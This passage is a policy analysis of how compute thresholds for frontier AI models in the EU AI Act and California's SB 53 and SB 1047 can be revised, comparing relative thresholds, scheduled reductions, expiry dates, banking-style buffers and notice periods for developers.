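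California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. The legislature decides whether to make the changes and can ignore the advice. Since a California bill normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it, a change recommended at the start of 2027 would probably apply from January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

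Under the vetoed SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could not have changed the rule that a newly trained model was covered only if its training cost more than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations, the bill's initial training threshold, cost about $70 million, so lowering that threshold would not have covered any more newly trained models.

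| Rule | Who decides | Time a change takes | Fall in compute needed meanwhile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times after drafting | 10^25 stays |
| SB 53 | Legislature and governor, after yearly advice | About 12 months from the advice | 6 times | 10^26 stays |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Agency, with a board's approval | One revision a year | 6 times between revisions | 10^26 would have stayed |

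President Biden's executive order was easier to change than any of these because it told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. It was also the easiest to abolish, since a president could revoke it alone, as President Trump did.

The faster procedures also allow narrower changes. The Commission can clearly change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, but it is doubtful whether a delegated act could replace training compute with a different measure. Under SB 1047, the agency could have changed only the compute figures. California's legislature can rewrite the whole definition, but only by passing a new law. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to prepare to replace a metric as well as update its value. Replacement may be needed because reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability, and changing the threshold's value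 cannot restore that link.

### What governments have done so far

No one had used these powers to change a threshold by early December 2026. California's first recommendations are not due until 1 January 2027, but the EU has had time to act.

Bertuzzi (2025), of the regulatory news service MLex, reported in July that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the classification.

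In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of rules to prioritise or set aside that year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that it had set aside the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. In November the AI Board, where member states advise on the Act, discussed new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's short summary, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention the threshold, but it may leave things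 out.

The November meeting came fourteen months after the date planned for the 2025 briefing. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability fell about eightfold in that time. Even the longest objection period could have run twice in those months, so the delay came from the Commission's failure to decide, not from the legal procedure.

### Whether the number should go up or down

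The Commission's hesitation is easier to understand because its advisers and critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Erben and colleagues would raise it because regulators have limited capacity and society adapts to new abilities. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less useful to criminals after defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws.

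They recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Anthropic wants the opposite change to the American threshold, from 10^26 to 10^25.

The argument about capacity has some force. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. If a thorough evaluation takes four people three months, the unit could evaluate 36 models a year, provided its staff did nothing else. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The EU would not have to examine all of them, because some developers will not offer their models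 in Europe. Hiring more evaluators would also solve the problem without exempting any model from the rules.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for raising the threshold to 10^26. At that level, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to identify the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but that would take up the staff time that a higher threshold was supposed to save.

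Reviewing thresholds twice a year remains good advice whichever direction is right, but the reviews need better evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators fund experiments that remove one improvement at a time from a training method and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Such experiments are very expensive at full scale, and companies have little reason to publish their own.

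A law with two thresholds would resolve part of the dispute. Developers whose models exceed the lower threshold, which would fall as algorithms improve, could be required only to report the model and its test results. The higher threshold could be set so that only as many models need full evaluation as the regulator has staff to examine.

### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A threshold can also move without any official decision if the law ties it to the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest known run, and the law would cover all new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

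*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, compared this with fixed thresholds. Its forecast assumes that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1 times a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after. It gives the largest model between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The rest is divided among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used most of the compute. The researchers ran this calculation 1,000 times with different random values.

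One forecast is that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval). In the same forecast, a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35. The first count is cumulative and the second is yearly, so comparing them requires totals for the same period. From 2025 to 2028, the median forecast adds 142 models above 10^25 FLOP, while the yearly medians for the relative threshold add up to about 60.

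The researchers checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within the 90% intervals. This is a weak test because they built the forecast with data from the same years. Their database includes only notable models, so their median forecasts for fixed thresholds are probably too low.

Covering a steady number of models makes it easier to plan a regulator's staffing, but models with a dangerous ability can still fall below the threshold. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, so does the threshold. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the ability sixfold a year, the ratio of that compute to the threshold falls by a factor of 30 a year. Within six months, developers could train a model with the ability without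 reaching the threshold.

One company can also raise the threshold for everyone else. If it trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27 and rivals' models at 5 × 10^26 are no longer covered. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among leading models instead, which a single run would affect less. Either way, regulators would need compute figures that most companies do not publish.

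A relative threshold cannot serve as a cap. Suppose a treaty limited every run to twice the largest so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could lawfully train a model with 10^27 FLOP, which would raise the limit to 2 × 10^27. After ten such doublings, runs could be about 1,000 times as large as at the start. A limit at or below the largest past run would prevent this. If everyone obeyed it, the limit would stay fixed, but a single larger run by a violator, or by a country outside the treaty, would raise it for all the parties.

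### Automatic schedules, expiry dates and emergency reviews

Under the EU and California rules, the threshold stays the same unless someone acts. Drafters can reverse this default by scheduling reductions in advance. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls by 14% a month would keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain and reach 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

The schedule could use the wrong rate. If algorithms improved only 2.5 times a year, the low estimate mentioned earlier, the threshold would be almost six times too low after two years. At the high estimate of 60 times a year, it would be 100 times too high. Even at the right rate, the schedule cannot run indefinitely. After four years the threshold would be about 7.7 × 10^22. That much compute costs around $54,000 at 2024 prices, so the rule would cover many student projects. A schedule therefore works best as a default that the regulator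 can correct at each review, with a minimum threshold that only a new law can lower.

A treaty might instead raise a cap a little every day, so that developers do not all start much larger runs on the day a pause ends. A cap that rose tenfold over five years would grow by 0.13% a day, or about 1.6 times a year. Even so, if algorithms also became six times more efficient each year, developers could train models equivalent to using 9.5 times more compute every year.

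An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a threshold, but it favors anyone who would prefer no rule. The London treaty of 1930 expired at the end of 1936, and its limits on national totals ended because the parties could not agree on new ones. Drafters can avoid this by specifying what replaces an expired number, as the 1936 treaty did with its 16-inch fallback for guns. For example, a law could provide that a trigger of 10^26 becomes 10^25 after 15 months unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. Companies that opposed the lower number would then want the review done on time.

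A new training method might produce a sudden gain, as reasoning training did with o1, that cannot wait for a scheduled review. Erben and colleagues would let officials call an extra review at any time. In some fields, EU law lets the Commission apply an urgent delegated act at once and withdraw it if Parliament or the Council objects, but Article 97 of the AI Act has no such procedure. The Commission's quickest option is to designate a single model, which involves no objection period. That works for one model but becomes slow if ten companies adopt the same method.

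### Rules borrowed from banking

Another approach leaves the threshold alone and changes how strict the duties are. Bank regulators do this with counter-cyclical buffers. They require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast, and relax the requirement in a downturn. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally.

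Each model's score would be its effective training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many users and systems it could affect. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.2 would score 10^25. If connecting it to more systems raised its reach factor to 0.6, its score would triple. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as network isolation, fewer tools or more audits.

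A public index would track how fast these scores were rising across the most important companies, along with test results. When the index rose quickly, a coordinating agency would normally tighten the controls on all of them, with some discretion. A model that crossed a declared danger level in a test could trigger stricter controls immediately. Mehta also proposes reviewing the reporting requirements at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk.

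This would respond to a surge in capability without a new law each time, but it would still require judgement, because somebody has to estimate effective compute, including the disputed gains from algorithms. The factors for autonomy and reach are measured against the highest in the industry, so they share a weakness with relative thresholds. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, a model's autonomy factor could fall from 0.5 to 0.25, halving its score even though the model had not changed. Companies could also dispute any finding of a surge, just as they could dispute a finding that progress had doubled.

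The banking rules are also slow to tighten, and tightening matters most for AI. Under the international Basel III standards, regulators can give banks up to 12 months' notice before a buffer increases, while reductions take effect at once. An AI regulator that gave 12 months' notice would tighten its controls after the compute needed for a given ability had fallen sixfold. Mehta proposes measuring surges over weeks or a few quarters instead. But the proposal begins as a voluntary pilot, because no US agency has the power to require it.

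### Notice for developers and control for legislators

Developers can fairly expect to know the rules before they spend money on a training run. How much notice they need depends on whether the threshold is a trigger or a cap. Suppose officials lower it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 when a developer has just started a run of 7 × 10^25. Under a trigger, the developer would have to arrange extra tests and reports. Since most runs last two to four months, 90 days' notice would let many developers finish training before the change took effect. Under a cap, the developer would have to stop early or abandon the model, which would have cost about $49 million to train at 2024 prices.

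Exempting every training run that has already begun would encourage companies to start as many as possible before the deadline. If a threshold triggers duties, drafters can avoid this by applying the new duties to any model that a company releases or uses internally after the notice period, regardless of when its training began. If it caps training, they could exempt only runs that developers had registered before officials announced the change.

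Legislators have reason to resist quick revisions, because the threshold determines which companies a law covers. An agency that can move it freely can extend the law to companies the legislature meant to leave out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would therefore require Congress to approve any new definition. In the EU, by contrast, a change takes effect unless legislators veto it. Congress cannot copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law.

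A legislature could instead let the agency move the threshold within a fixed range and reserve larger changes for itself. A wider range would last longer. At the sixfold rate, an agency that started at 10^26 would reach a floor of 10^25 in about 15 months. It would reach a floor of 10^24 in a little over two and a half years, which is enough time for a legislature to pass an ordinary bill.
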